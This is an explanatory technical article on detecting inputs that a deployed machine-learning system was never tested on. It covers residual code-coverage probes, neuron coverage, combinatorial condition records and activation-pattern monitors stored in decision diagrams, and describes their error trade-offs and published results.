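# Detecting inputs that a deployed AI system was never tested on, using a compact record of its test coverage

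## What it means for an input to be untested

Developers test a machine-learning system on a finite set of cases before they deploy it. Once deployed, the system receives inputs that the developers did not choose, and some of them resemble nothing in the test set. Good test results are weak evidence of how it will handle those inputs. One remedy is to keep a compact record of what testing covered, compare each new input with that record while the system runs, and raise an alarm when the input falls outside it. The methods for doing this come from software testing, formal verification (mathematical proof that a program has some property), research on detecting unusual inputs to machine-learning models, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside those models).

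The idea is easiest to follow in ordinary software, where "untested" has a fairly exact meaning.

### Probes on the code that testing missed

Software testers judge thoroughness by test coverage, the share of some defined set of items that the tests exercised. The items may be a program's statements, its branches, or whole paths through it. Coverage seldom reaches 100%, partly because some paths in a program's text can never run, and no procedure can identify exactly which ones. As testing researchers at the University of Oregon point out, a team that settles for 90% is assuming that the remaining 10% either cannot run or runs so rarely that it hardly matters. Avionics developers may have to justify that assumption for every block of code that no test reached, but in other fields it often goes unstated.

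*Residual Test Coverage Monitoring* (Pavlopoulou and Young, 1999) describes a tool that detects when users of a Java program run code that was never tested. The tool splits the program into basic blocks, which are stretches of code with no branching inside them, and puts a probe, a short instruction that records when the block runs, at the start of each one. After some test runs, the tool produces a new copy of the program with probes only in the blocks that have not run. A few rounds later, the only probes left are in the residue, the code that testing never reached, and developers can ship the program in that form. Normally no probe fires, but if one does, a user has just run untested code.

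Monitoring only the code that tests haven't exercised adds little running time, because the busiest code runs in almost every test and so loses its probes first. On a 55-line sorting program, a full set of probes raised the running time from 24 seconds to 55. By the third run, which used a sorting algorithm that earlier tests had already exercised, the program took 20 seconds with or without the remaining probes. Overhead on a 650-line elevator simulation fell from about 15% to 1.5% after two rounds. On the monitoring tool itself, which is about 4,000 lines long, it fell from 9.3% to less than Pavlopoulou and Young could measure. These programs are small, and they measured only the monitoring overhead and did not collect reports from real users.

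A probe can fire even when the output is correct. Pavlopoulou and Young still count the event as valuable because it shows that somebody wrongly assumed this code would never or almost never run.

Blocks are a coarse unit, though. The University of Oregon's *Residual Coverage Monitoring for Java Programs* notes that a very rare path can consist entirely of very common blocks. Suppose a program has two if-statements in a row, each of which goes either way half the time. Tests may run all four branches thousands of times without ever taking both "then" branches in the same pass. By then every block probe is gone, so the monitor doesn't record the new path when a user triggers it.

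In 2007 Chilimbi, Nori and Vaswani, in *Quantifying the Effectiveness of Testing via Efficient Residual Path Profiling*, extended the method to paths. Vaswani (2007), in *Efficient Online Path Profiling*, his doctoral thesis, sets out the mechanism:

1. The compiler attaches a weight to each jump between blocks in a function, chosen so that the sum of weights along a path is different for every path.
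2. Developers run the test suite and note which sums occur.
3. The compiler adds a second set of weights, which gives small, closely packed numbers to the tested paths alone. A short array, indexed by those numbers, stores the original sum of each tested path.
4. The deployed program adds up both sums as it runs. On an untested path, either the second sum points outside the array or the first sum fails to match the stored entry.

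The average overhead was 13%. The profiler can shorten the array further by treating tested paths with large numbers as untested. Developers then get some false reports, which they can filter out later.

Vaswani tried this on nine benchmark programs and two PC games. He had no real field data, so for the benchmarks he treated a set of smaller inputs as testing and the full reference inputs as use. For the games, he compared sessions of five to ten minutes with a much longer one. On average, 18.9% of the paths that ran in simulated use were untested. These paths made up an average of 4.5% of path executions, but nearly all of that average comes from one benchmark, where they accounted for 47%. In eight of the other ten programs, the figure rounded to zero. A larger collection of test inputs, tried on a partly different group of programs, brought the share of untested paths down to 3.6%.

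The choice of items matters as much as the amount of testing. On average, 48.9% of the untested paths lay in functions where tests had already covered every individual jump that the run used, so a monitor that checked only jumps would have missed them. When Vaswani also counted paths that cross a function call, the average untested share for the five programs that allow the comparison rose from about 28% to about 36% on the same inputs.

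### Why the method fails for a neural network

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of numbers from the layer before it and passes the result through a fixed function. The output is the neuron's activation for that input, and a layer's activation is the vector of its neurons' outputs. Images of a foggy road and a sunny one go through essentially the same operations in the same order, but with different numbers. The network has no branch that a programmer wrote for fog, so how it handles fog depends on the weights set during training.

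Residual monitoring cannot detect untested inputs here, because a single test runs all the code. The tool then removes all its probes, so no later input can trigger one. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) found that in most of the systems it tested, a single randomly picked input reached 100% of the code while activating fewer than 10% of the neurons. The paper proposed counting neurons instead of statements, and defined neuron coverage as the share of neurons whose activation rises above a chosen threshold for at least one test input.

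The analogy with code is loose, however. A statement either runs or does not, whereas a neuron's output varies continuously. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) therefore calls for criteria that describe how the outputs in a layer spread out and vary together. Code coverage also assumes that inputs which reach the same code are alike. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) points out that a network has no explicit logic like that of code, and that a handful of inputs is usually enough for high neuron coverage, which makes a high score hard to interpret. Researchers have nonetheless kept the basic approach. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025), for example, defines coverage over neuron activity, with separate measures for a neuron's main range and its boundary range.

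Neuron coverage can miss a new combination of familiar activations, just as block coverage can miss a rare path made of common blocks. Pei and colleagues imagine a classifier that sorts images into faces and cars, with one neuron that responds to noses and another that responds to red. Ordinary test images may activate each neuron many times, but never both in the same image. A photograph of a clown would then produce a new combination, even though each neuron already counts as covered.

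A coverage measure for a network has to count either kinds of input, such as weather conditions and types of road, or the network's internal states, rather than code.

### Four sets that an input can fall outside

Researchers usually call an unfamiliar input out-of-distribution (OOD), which means it is unlike inputs drawn from a certain reference set. The term is ambiguous unless the writer specifies that set. Four different sets are in common use, and writers often switch between them.

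Inputs are usually judged out-of-distribution (OOD) relative to the training data. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the established meaning of OOD as a difference between the conditions in training and those in evaluation or deployment. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) formally define the in-distribution domain as every input drawn from the same distribution as the training set, and a perfect OOD monitor as one that accepts exactly those inputs. But a finite training set does not fix where its distribution ends. When Guérin and colleagues brightened an image classifier's test photographs step by step, its accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%, but the training set does not determine at which step the photographs became out-of-distribution.

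Taken literally, "untested" refers to the test data. OOD researchers by convention treat a dataset's test split as in-distribution, as Guérin and colleagues note, so in their experiments it hardly differs from the training data. A deployed system's test data can differ a good deal from its training data. Training shapes what the system does, and testing provides evidence about it. If the training set contained night scenes and the test set did not, the system may handle night driving well, but nobody has checked. The reverse also happens, because careful testers add hard cases unlike anything in the training data.

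The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions in which developers intend a system to operate. For an automated car, these include geography, weather, roads and traffic. The ODD is written in words, and *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) separates it from the distribution of the raw sensor data. For example, an ageing camera can change the pixels while the car stays on the same roads in the same weather. Training and test sets are only samples from the domain and can leave out parts of it. A result from one domain does not carry over to a wider one without further evidence, so *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) treats the domain as part of the evaluation claim.

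Last come the inputs on which the system is correct. Guérin and colleagues call this set the model's scope. If f(x) is the model's output for an input x, and Ω(x) is the true answer, the scope is

D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }.

The scope is specific to one model. Retraining the network will probably change it, even if the data and the operating domain stay the same. Anyone with labelled data can work out which of those inputs fall inside the scope, but a live input has no label, so a monitor can only estimate whether it does.

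Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use a traffic-sign detector to distinguish three cases. Suppose a company builds the detector for the European market. A Chinese sign lies outside the operating domain. A rare sign that appears in only a few training images lies inside the domain, but the model may not have learned it. The model may still misread a third sign that has enough training images, because the settings that gave the best overall score work poorly for it. One can add a fourth case, an untested sign. It lies inside the domain, the training data covers it, and the model reads it perfectly, but no tester ever showed it to the model.

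### Monitors and their errors

A coverage record stores what testing covered in a compact form that a program can query while the system runs. A monitor checks each live input against the record and raises an alarm if the record doesn't cover it. A monitor that also blocks or reroutes such inputs before the system answers is a gate. Vaswani's array of tested paths is a coverage record. The comparison at the end of each path is a monitor but not a gate, because the program continues whatever the result.

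A monitor can miss an untested kind of input, or it can raise a false alarm on an input within the tested range. Most monitors for neural networks score how unfamiliar an input looks and raise the alarm when the score is above some threshold, so a lower threshold means fewer misses but more false alarms. The table shows this trade-off for a hypothetical monitor that receives 10,000 inputs within the tested range and 100 untested ones.

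| Threshold | Untested inputs caught | Misses | False alarms | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 50 | 100 | 1% | 33% |
| Medium | 80 | 20 | 500 | 5% | 14% |
| Low | 95 | 5 | 2,000 | 20% | 5% |

Papers often report two summary figures, FPR95 and AUROC. FPR95 is the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the OOD inputs, which is 20% here. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the share of OOD inputs caught against the false-alarm rate. It equals the chance that the detector gives a random OOD input a higher score than a random in-distribution one, so guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect detector yields 1. Joining the three settings in the table with straight lines gives an AUROC of about 0.94, yet 19 in 20 alarms at the low threshold are false because untested inputs are rare. AUROC averages over all thresholds,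 but an operator has to choose one. Hodge and colleagues advise developers to specify a false-positive rate at a stated true-positive rate, because a requirement for "a robust OOD detector" can't be measured.

Both figures also depend on what the evaluators chose as OOD. Guérin and colleagues describe the usual options: images of classes that the model has no label for, images altered by noise, blur or bad weather, and images that an attacker has modified to cause errors. An AUROC therefore measures a detector on one pair of datasets, and the same detector can do much better or worse on another.

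### Three views of what to detect

One group of methods keeps a list of what was tested. Each entry may be a combination of conditions, such as fog at night, or an activation pattern, which reduces a layer's activations to a short code, such as on or off for each neuron. An input that matches no entry counts as untested, even if it looks ordinary, and the method then stops the system or at least gives a warning.

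Other researchers measure how close an input is to tested inputs in a network's learned representation. The record then holds either a summary of the tested activations or a selection of exemplars, which are stored activations from real inputs that each represent a region. The detector flags an input when the nearest exemplar is too far away.

The remaining view, held by Guérin and colleagues, is that the purpose of a monitor is to catch the model's errors, not to detect novelty. They think researchers should judge a monitor by the errors it catches, whether or not the inputs that led to them were new.

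## Listing the tested combinations of conditions

A list of tested conditions can reuse the vocabulary of the operational design domain. Testers label each test case with a few named conditions, such as weather, light and type of road, and record each combination of settings that occurred. After deployment, software labels each live input the same way, and the system stops if the input's combination is not in the record.

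This kind of coverage record is easy to understand. Each alarm comes with a reason, for example that no test had fog at night, so the developers know which test to add. They don't have to choose a threshold for how unfamiliar an input may look. The record also works without access to the model's weights. This matters because governments and other customers often acquire models whose internals they cannot inspect, as *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) points out.

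The record has to include combinations because ordinary conditions can cause failures when they occur together. Kuhn (2023), in *Assured Autonomy through Combinatorial Methods*, a talk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives two examples from driving. In one, a camera failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky. In the other, sensors missed street signs, lane markings and pedestrians because of the car's shifting angle in rain and the direction of the sun. If the tests had included white trucks and bright skies only separately, a checklist of single conditions would not have flagged the combination as untested.

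Storing only complete scenarios has the opposite problem, because a monitor that required an exact match might raise an alarm on most of the scenarios the system encounters. Twenty conditions with four values each make about 1.1 trillion scenarios, so a million tested ones would be less than a millionth of the total.

### A few conditions at a time

Combinatorial testing, a method from software engineering, takes a middle course. A t-way combination is a particular setting of t conditions at once, such as "fog and night" for t = 2. Let U^t be the set of all valid t-way combinations, and D^t the set of those that occur in a dataset D. The t-way coverage of D is

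CC^t(D) = |D^t| / |U^t|,

where the bars stand for the number of members in a set.

Take three conditions: weather (clear, rain or fog), light (day or night) and road (city or motorway). They make 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 scenarios. They also make 16 pairs: six of weather and light, six of weather and road, and four of light and road. Suppose testers run clear-day-city, clear-night-motorway, rain-day-motorway and rain-night-city. Each test contains three pairs and no pair occurs twice, so the four tests cover 12 of the 16 pairs, or 75%. The four missing pairs all involve fog.

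| Live input | Untested pairs | Monitor at t = 2 | Monitor at t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, day, city | none | passes | passes |
| Clear, day, motorway | none | passes | flagged |
| Fog, day, city | fog-day, fog-city | flagged | flagged |

A monitor that checks two settings at a time (t = 2) passes a motorway on a clear day because one test had clear weather by day, another had a motorway in clear weather, and a third had a motorway by day. No test had all three settings, so a monitor that checks three at a time flags the combination.

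To compare two datasets, Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) introduced set difference combinatorial coverage. With source data D_S and target data D_T, it is

SDCC^t(D_T, D_S) = |D_T^t \ D_S^t| / |D_T^t|,

where D_T^t \ D_S^t is the set of combinations that occur in the target but not in the source. Despite the name, a high value means poor coverage: 0 means that the source contains every combination in the target, and 1 means that it contains none of them. For a coverage monitor, D_S is the test set, and D_T can be a single live input. At t = 2, fog-day-city scores 2/3, because two of its three pairs are untested, and clear-day-motorway scores 0.

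A monitor could also grade its alarms. In *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage*, Katragadda, Cody and colleagues (2023) count an input's missing combinations for every t from 1 to 6, weight each one by 1/t, and add up the weights. They use the score to decide which data people should label next, but it would also work on live inputs. Fog-day-city scores 1 + 2/2 + 1/3, or about 2.3, while clear-day-motorway scores only 1/3. The weights matter less as the list of conditions grows. With twenty conditions, one input contains 38,760 six-way combinations and only 190 pairs, so missing six-way combinations can easily outweigh the rest.

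How large t should be depends on how many conditions must coincide to cause a failure. For ordinary software, Kuhn reports a NIST study of 15 years of medical device recall data, in which a single factor caused 65% of the software faults and one or two factors accounted for 96%. Faults in server software were more complex, but no failure in the software he surveyed involved more than six factors. Covering every combination of a few conditions also takes relatively few tests. Lanus and Freeman (2025) explain in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* that the number of tests in an efficient design grows only with the logarithm of the number of conditions, if t and the number of values per condition stay fixed.

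Kuhn leaves open whether failures of autonomous systems also involve so few factors. This matters because, when t is small, the record soon contains every combination of t conditions. In the driving example, two more tests, fog-day-city and fog-night-motorway, would cover the four remaining pairs. At t = 2 the monitor would then raise no alarm for any of the 12 scenarios, although testers would have tried only six.

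### What the record costs to store

A bitmap is enough for combinations of a few conditions. It stores one bit for each possible combination, which is 1 if the tests covered that combination and 0 if they did not. To check a live input, the monitor looks up the bit for each of the input's combinations and raises an alarm if any is 0. For twenty conditions with four values each, the bitmap sizes are as follows.

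| Conditions at a time | Lookups per input | Possible combinations | Size of bitmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 190 | 3,040 | 380 bytes |
| 3 | 1,140 | 72,960 | 9 kB |
| 4 | 4,845 | 1,240,320 | 155 kB |
| 6 | 38,760 | 158,760,960 | 20 MB |
| 20 (full scenarios) | 1 | 1.1 trillion | 137 GB |

Memory is not an obstacle up to t = 6. A bitmap of full scenarios is impractical, but nearly all its bits would be 0, so it makes more sense to store only the scenarios that testers tried.

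A Bloom filter stores such a list compactly, with a small error rate. It starts as an array of zeros. To add a scenario, a program applies several hash functions, each of which converts the scenario into a position in the array, and writes a 1 at each position. To look up a scenario, the program computes its positions again. If any of them holds a 0, the scenario is not on the list. If they all hold a 1, the scenario is probably on the list, but those bits may have been set by other scenarios. For an error rate p, a well-designed filter needs about 1.44 × log₂(1/p) bits per entry. At 1%, that is 9.6 bits, so a million full scenarios fit in about 1.2 MB.

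The filter accepts every tested scenario, so it causes no false alarms. Its only error is to accept an untested scenario, which for a monitor is a miss, the more dangerous mistake. At the 1% setting, it accepts about one untested scenario in a hundred, and it accepts the same ones every time because the hash functions don't change. The filter also saves only a modest amount of memory here. Recording one of four values takes two bits, so a full scenario takes 40 bits and an exact list of a million takes 5 MB. A filter makes more sense when the descriptions are much longer.

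No published monitor appears to store a learned system's tested conditions in a bitmap or a Bloom filter, so these figures are illustrative. Lanus and Freeman write that researchers have applied combinatorial testing to AI mainly before deployment, and that its use for monitoring is still a proposal. Lanus, Lee and Freeman (2024) outline one such use in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, a slide presentation with the same title as the 2022 paper. In their example, someone has a model trained in the desert and a mission in the Arctic, and software compares the two sets of conditions. If the model's data lacks specific conditions of the mission, the system alerts a person whenever it operates in those conditions.

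The closest published design is for ordinary software. When a program runs several threads in parallel, the order in which they access shared memory varies from run to run, and testing covers only some of the possible orders. Yu and Narayanasamy (2009) propose encoding the tested, correct orders in the program's executable file and having the processor enforce them. They expect this to slow the program only slightly, because untested orders seldom come up. The processor can usually restore a tested order by making one thread wait, but a self-driving car that was never tested in fog can't change the weather, so its monitor can only raise an alarm.

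Yu and Narayanasamy store only orders that turned out to be correct. A record of conditions needs a similar rule, so that a combination the system failed in testing does not count as safe. A single success is also weak evidence of safety. In conventional software, the same input normally triggers the same fault, so one test of a combination can be enough to find it. But Ahamed, Aggarwal and colleagues note in *ATTL* that one observation is rarely sufficient in statistical learning. Fog at night, for example, covers countless different images, and the network may get the first one right by luck. If testers draw 59 such images at random and the system handles them all, they can be 95% confident that it handles at least 95% of that kind. Replacing each bit with a one-byte counter would allow such a rule and increase the record of three-way combinations from 9 kB to 73 kB. The extra memory is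 trivial, but the extra tests would take substantial work.

### Do missing combinations predict errors?

An alarm for uncovered combinations would be of little use if inputs with those combinations produced no more errors than others. The published experiments mostly compare new data with training data, not with a separate test set, so their results apply only indirectly to what testers checked.

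Ahamed and colleagues used 32,000 small satellite images from California, a quarter of which show an aeroplane. They trained a network on 21,151 images from the south of the state and applied it to 10,849 from the north. Its accuracy was 98% on southern images and 92.19% on northern ones. A network trained on the northern images and applied to the southern ones showed no such drop, even though it had about half as many training images.

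Differences in coverage may explain the drop in accuracy. The dataset described the images only by location, so Ahamed and colleagues derived twelve conditions from the pixels: the mean and the variance of red, green, blue, hue, saturation and luminance, each split into three bins. They paired each bin with the correct label, plane or no plane, which gives 72 possible pairs. The northern images contain 67 of these and the southern images 60. Eight of the 67 northern pairs never occur in the south, a set difference of 0.12. One of the 60 southern pairs never occurs in the north, a set difference of 0.02. The larger set difference coincides with the drop in accuracy, but this is one pair of regions, and Kuhn, who presents the same case, says the link between such differences and accuracy needs much more study.

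Adding the missing combinations to the training data helped more than adding random images. Ahamed and colleagues added 395 northern images with four-way combinations absent from the southern set, and reached an average accuracy of 96.47%. With 395 random northern images they reached 94.90%, and with 879 random ones 96.15%. The comparison somewhat favours the targeted images, because they removed each added image from the test set. If images with missing combinations are harder, removing them made the remaining test easier. They acknowledge this and suggest measuring the original model's accuracy separately on images with and without missing combinations.

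Cody and colleagues carried out a test of that kind with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained a network on 9,000 upright digits and then gave it rotated ones, 10,000 at each angle. They described every image by four conditions:

- which digit it shows;
- whether that digit has a closed loop;
- how bright the image is on average, in four bins;
- which of 25 regions it falls into according to an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code.

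An image counted as uncovered if at least one of its six pairs never occurred among the upright images.

| Rotation | Accuracy on all images | Share of the rotated set's pairs that are new | Uncovered images | Accuracy on covered images | Accuracy on uncovered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 7% | 1.6% | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 75% | 5% | 3.8% | 76% | 51% |
| 60° | 27% | 7% | 21.3% | 31% | 10% |
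| 90° | 17% | 9% | 31.5% | 21% | 9% |

At every angle, the network did clearly worse on uncovered images, so a missing pair does help predict errors. However, an alarm on every uncovered image would have missed most of the errors. Based on the figures in the table, it would have caught roughly 7% of them at 30° and 35% at 90°. The training set contained no digits turned on their side, yet 68% of the images rotated by 90° count as covered, and the network misreads about four in five of those.

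A live monitor could not have used this record as it stands, because the digit and its loop both come from the correct answer, which is unknown when a live image arrives. The aeroplane study has the same problem, because every pair it counts at t = 2 includes the label. A monitor would have to leave the label out or replace it with the model's own prediction, which is least reliable on the inputs that matter most.

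The share of new pairs in the rotated set also hardly changes as accuracy collapses. Cody and colleagues found that the reverse measure, the share of the training set's pairs that the rotated images lack, tracked the drop in accuracy much better, rising steadily from 4% at 15° to 28% at 90°. This measure could help someone compare a day of live data with the training set. It adds nothing when checking one input at a time, because for a single image both shares depend only on how many of its pairs appear in the training set.

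Combinations added information that the learned regions alone did not provide. When Cody and colleagues counted every image in a region as uncovered if any image there had a new pair, the difference in accuracy between covered and uncovered images almost disappeared. At 60°, accuracy was 31% on covered images and 26% on uncovered ones, and at 90° it was slightly higher on the uncovered images. But without the autoencoder condition, they found no correlation between coverage and error, because loops and brightness barely change when a digit turns. They had added that condition because it responds to rotation, whereas developers of a deployed system don't know in advance which change they will need to detect.

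Results also differ considerably between datasets. In *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification*, Cody and Freeman (2023) tried to reduce that dependence with metric learning, which transforms the data so that cases of different classes lie further apart. They trained three simple classifiers on each of six public datasets, on subjects such as wine, rice, yeast and breast cancer. For each classifier, they divided the test cases into those it got right and those it got wrong, and measured the share of the training set's combinations missing from each group. They took a larger difference in this share between the groups as a sign that coverage anticipates errors better.

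Six datasets, each tested at t = 2, 3 and 4, gave 18 comparisons between the original conditions and the learned ones. The best of three metric-learning methods produced a larger difference in ten of them, no significant change in five and a smaller difference in three. Results improved for wine and got worse for rice at every t. Cody and Freeman conclude that metric learning helps but that results still depend significantly on the dataset.

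Even that result is probably too favourable. Cody and Freeman report whichever of the three methods scored highest in each comparison, and they fitted the learned spaces to all the data, including the test cases and their labels. Group size is also a problem. If a classifier is right nine times in ten, the group of errors is much smaller than the group of correct answers, so it will contain fewer combinations even if the errors are random. The method as described does not correct for this. Cody and Freeman also find that the difference grows with the classifier's accuracy, as it would if group size explained part of it.

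Metric learning also removes the list's main advantage. Because the learned dimensions have no names, a tester can no longer see from an alarm that fog at night was missing from the tests.

### Choosing the conditions and reading them from the data

The list can reveal a gap only if it includes the relevant condition. Lanus, Lee and Freeman cite a classifier that was supposed to distinguish huskies from wolves but had learned to detect snow, because its training images lacked combinations such as huskies in snow. A record of breed, pose and time of day could be complete and still lack the information needed to reveal this gap, which would appear if the record also included the background. Adding every condition anyone can think of would cause false alarms, because irrelevant conditions create gaps that don't affect the system.

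Lanus and Freeman describe a way to find which conditions matter. Researchers build a test set that covers all the combinations under study. They leave one combination out of the training data, train a model from scratch, and compare its accuracy on test cases with and without that combination. They repeat this for each combination, keeping the amount of training data and everything else constant. On a set of satellite images of aircraft, image resolution, the type of landscape and the hour of day affected both precision (how many of the reported aircraft were real) and recall (how many of the real aircraft the model found). Season affected only recall, and the camera's maximum angle from the vertical affected neither.

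The procedure takes a lot of compute because every combination needs its own training run. Twenty conditions with four values each would require 3,040 runs for the pairs alone, which is realistic only for small models. The procedure also tests only conditions that somebody has already recorded, so it can show that season or camera angle doesn't need to be on the list, but not that snow is missing from it.

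The other difficulty is establishing which conditions a live input contains. Lanus and Freeman note that this can be hard even for data already collected. Instruments such as clocks and satellite positioning give reliable values, but those values may be a poor guide to what the camera sees. Ahamed and colleagues give the example of midnight in July, which produces very different images in Australia and in Greenland. In much of Greenland, the sun is still up. Pixel statistics such as the ones they used for the aeroplanes are exact and always available, but a medium variance in saturation means little to someone deciding what to test next.

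Detecting conditions such as fog usually requires another classifier. If that classifier labels a foggy road as clear, the monitor looks up the wrong combination and may let an untested input pass. Small error rates add up over a long list of conditions. If a system reads each of twenty conditions correctly 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, it will get all twenty right for only 82% of inputs. Some errors in the other 18% will cause false alarms, and others will let untested inputs pass.

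A value that is missing from the list causes a worse problem. If the only weather values are clear, rain and fog, a classifier that has to choose among them will mislabel snow. If it picks rain, which the record lists as tested, the snow will pass as tested too. Adding a "none of these" value helps only if the classifier can recognise weather it never saw in training, which is the original problem in a smaller component. Designers can avoid this classification problem by using only conditions that a clock, a map or a thermometer supplies, but those can't capture visual conditions such as a white truck against a bright sky.

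## Listing the activation patterns seen in testing

A list of conditions can't help when nobody thought to include the condition that matters, such as snow in the pictures of wolves. Developers can instead run their tested inputs through the finished network, record the internal states that occur in one of its layers, and raise an alarm when a live input produces a state that is not in the record. They don't have to name the conditions or use an extra classifier to recognise ones such as fog.

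The method has drawbacks that a list of conditions avoids. It requires access to the network's internals, and developers have to rebuild the record whenever they retrain the network, because the same input will then produce different activations. Alarms also come without a human-readable explanation.

### Reducing each neuron to on or off

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, store one bit per neuron. They monitor a layer close to the output, where neurons tend to respond to high-level features of an image. The neurons in this layer use ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. Each neuron is therefore either at zero, which counts as off, or above zero, which counts as on. For an image classifier, the procedure is as follows:

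1. Run every training image through the trained network.
2. If the network classifies the image correctly, note the layer's activation pattern, with 1 for each neuron that is on and 0 for each that is off.
3. Add the pattern to the set for that class. A classifier for ten digits has ten sets.
4. Enlarge each set with patterns that differ from a stored one in only a few bits.
5. After deployment, look up each live image's pattern in the set for the class that the network predicts. If the pattern is not there, raise an alarm.

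Step 2 leaves out misclassified images, just as Yu and Narayanasamy leave out incorrect thread orders.

The reference set here is the training data, but the same steps work with test data. Test sets are usually smaller, so more ordinary inputs could fall outside the record. However, patterns from test images may be a better guide to ordinary use, because networks fit their training images unusually well. One network in this study classified 99.98% of its training images correctly but only 96.73% of new ones.

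### Storing the patterns in a decision diagram

Cheng and colleagues store each set as a binary decision diagram (BDD), which works like a flowchart of yes-or-no questions. Take a layer of four neurons with the stored patterns 1010, 1011 and 0010. A diagram for this set can ask:

- Is neuron 2 on? If so, the pattern is not in the set.
- Is neuron 3 off? If so, the pattern is not in the set.
- Is neuron 1 on? If so, the pattern is in the set.
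- Is neuron 4 off? If so, the pattern is in the set. If not, it isn't.

A lookup takes at most one question per neuron, however many patterns the set contains. The diagram stays small because it merges parts that patterns share and skips questions that make no difference. Its size depends on the order of the questions. If the diagram above started with neuron 1 and went in numerical order, it would need six questions instead of four, because neurons 2 and 3 would each need a separate question on each branch. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, a tutorial by Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), notes that finding the best order is computationally hard in general, but rules of thumb can shrink the diagram before deployment. Unlike a Bloom filter, a BDD is exact, so a lookup never reports a new pattern as a stored one.

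### Accepting patterns that are nearly the same

The Hamming distance H(p, q) between two patterns is the number of positions in which they differ. If Z is the set of patterns observed for a class, the enlarged set at distance γ is

Z^γ = { p : H(p, q) ≤ γ for some q in Z }.

Enlarging a set of patterns by distance 1 takes little computation with a BDD. A program removes the condition on one neuron at a time and merges the results. For example, 1010 becomes ?010, 1?10, 10?0 and 101?, where ? stands for either value.

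With the three stored patterns in the example, the monitor behaves like this:

| Distance allowed | Patterns accepted, out of 16 | 1110 | 0101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | flagged | flagged |
| 1 | 10 | accepted | flagged |
| 2 | 15 | accepted | flagged |
| 3 | 16 | accepted | accepted |

The pattern 1110 differs from 1010 only in the second neuron. It may come from an ordinary image that pushed this neuron slightly above zero, in which case accepting it prevents a false alarm. It may also come from an untested kind of object whose new feature activated the neuron, in which case accepting it is a miss. The monitor can't distinguish the two cases because the bits are identical. At distance 1, the monitor accepts seven patterns that no tested input produced, and at distance 2 it flags only 0101.

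Pei and colleagues' clown example shows how much a single bit can matter. Suppose ordinary faces switch on the nose neuron but not the red neuron. A clown switches on both, so its pattern is new, but it differs from the face pattern by only one bit. A monitor that allows a distance of 1 therefore accepts the clown as a face.

Cheng and colleagues tested the method on two networks. The first classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, and they monitored all 40 neurons in its last hidden layer. The second classifies German traffic signs. For this network, they built a monitor only for stop signs and used a quarter of the 84 neurons in the monitored layer.

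| Network | Overall error rate | Distance | Images flagged | Flagged images that the network got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1.19% | 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% |
| | | 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% |
| | | 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% |
| Stop signs | 3.27% | 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| | | 1 | 15.0% | 19.44% |
| | | 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% |
| | | 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% |

Images with unseen patterns were much more likely than average to be misclassified. As the distance grows, a larger share of alarms are real errors, but the monitor also misses more errors. For digits, the figures imply that it flagged 69% of all errors at distance 0, 37% at distance 1 and only 16% at distance 2. The percentages for stop signs are consistent with a sample of only 240 images. If so, the 54.54% in the last row means six errors among eleven flagged images.

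These images came from the same datasets as the training images, so the table doesn't show how well the monitor detects an untested kind of input. The tuning also adapts the monitor to mistakes on familiar kinds of image, because Cheng and colleagues recommend raising the distance until an alarm on a labelled validation image is likely to coincide with an error.

They also argue that an alarm is always genuine, because the record contains every pattern from the correctly classified training images. This is true only in the sense that an alarm proves no such image of the predicted class had a similar pattern. The image may still look ordinary to a person, and the answer may still be right.

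### Choosing which neurons to record

BDDs become impractical beyond about 200 variables, and many layers have more neurons than that. Cheng and colleagues therefore keep only the neurons that most influence the decision. They measure the influence of neuron i by the derivative ∂n_c/∂n_i, which is how much the output for class c changes when the neuron's value changes slightly, and keep neurons for which it is large, whether positive or negative. In the last layer before the output, this derivative is usually the weight of the connection. The monitor accepts any value for the neurons left out, so it misses anything new that appears only in them.

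Building a BDD can exhaust memory well before 200 neurons. In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) ran out of memory at 8 GB when they tried to build one for all 84 neurons of a layer.

A plain list avoids this limit. Storing the patterns from 60,000 images takes at most 300 kB at 40 bits per pattern, or 7.5 MB at 1,000 bits. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan describe a later method that keeps such a list on a graphics processor, compares a live pattern with all the stored ones in parallel and counts the differing bits. The work per lookup grows with the number of stored patterns, but graphics processors are good at this kind of comparison. The method also handles convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across an image, by first condensing each filter's output.

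### Boxes around the recorded values

An on-off pattern ignores how strongly a neuron responds. If a live input drives a neuron to ten times its highest tested value, the bit is still 1. Henzinger and colleagues instead record the lowest and highest activation of each neuron. These bounds form a rectangle for two neurons and a box for more. The monitor raises an alarm if any neuron's activation falls outside its range.

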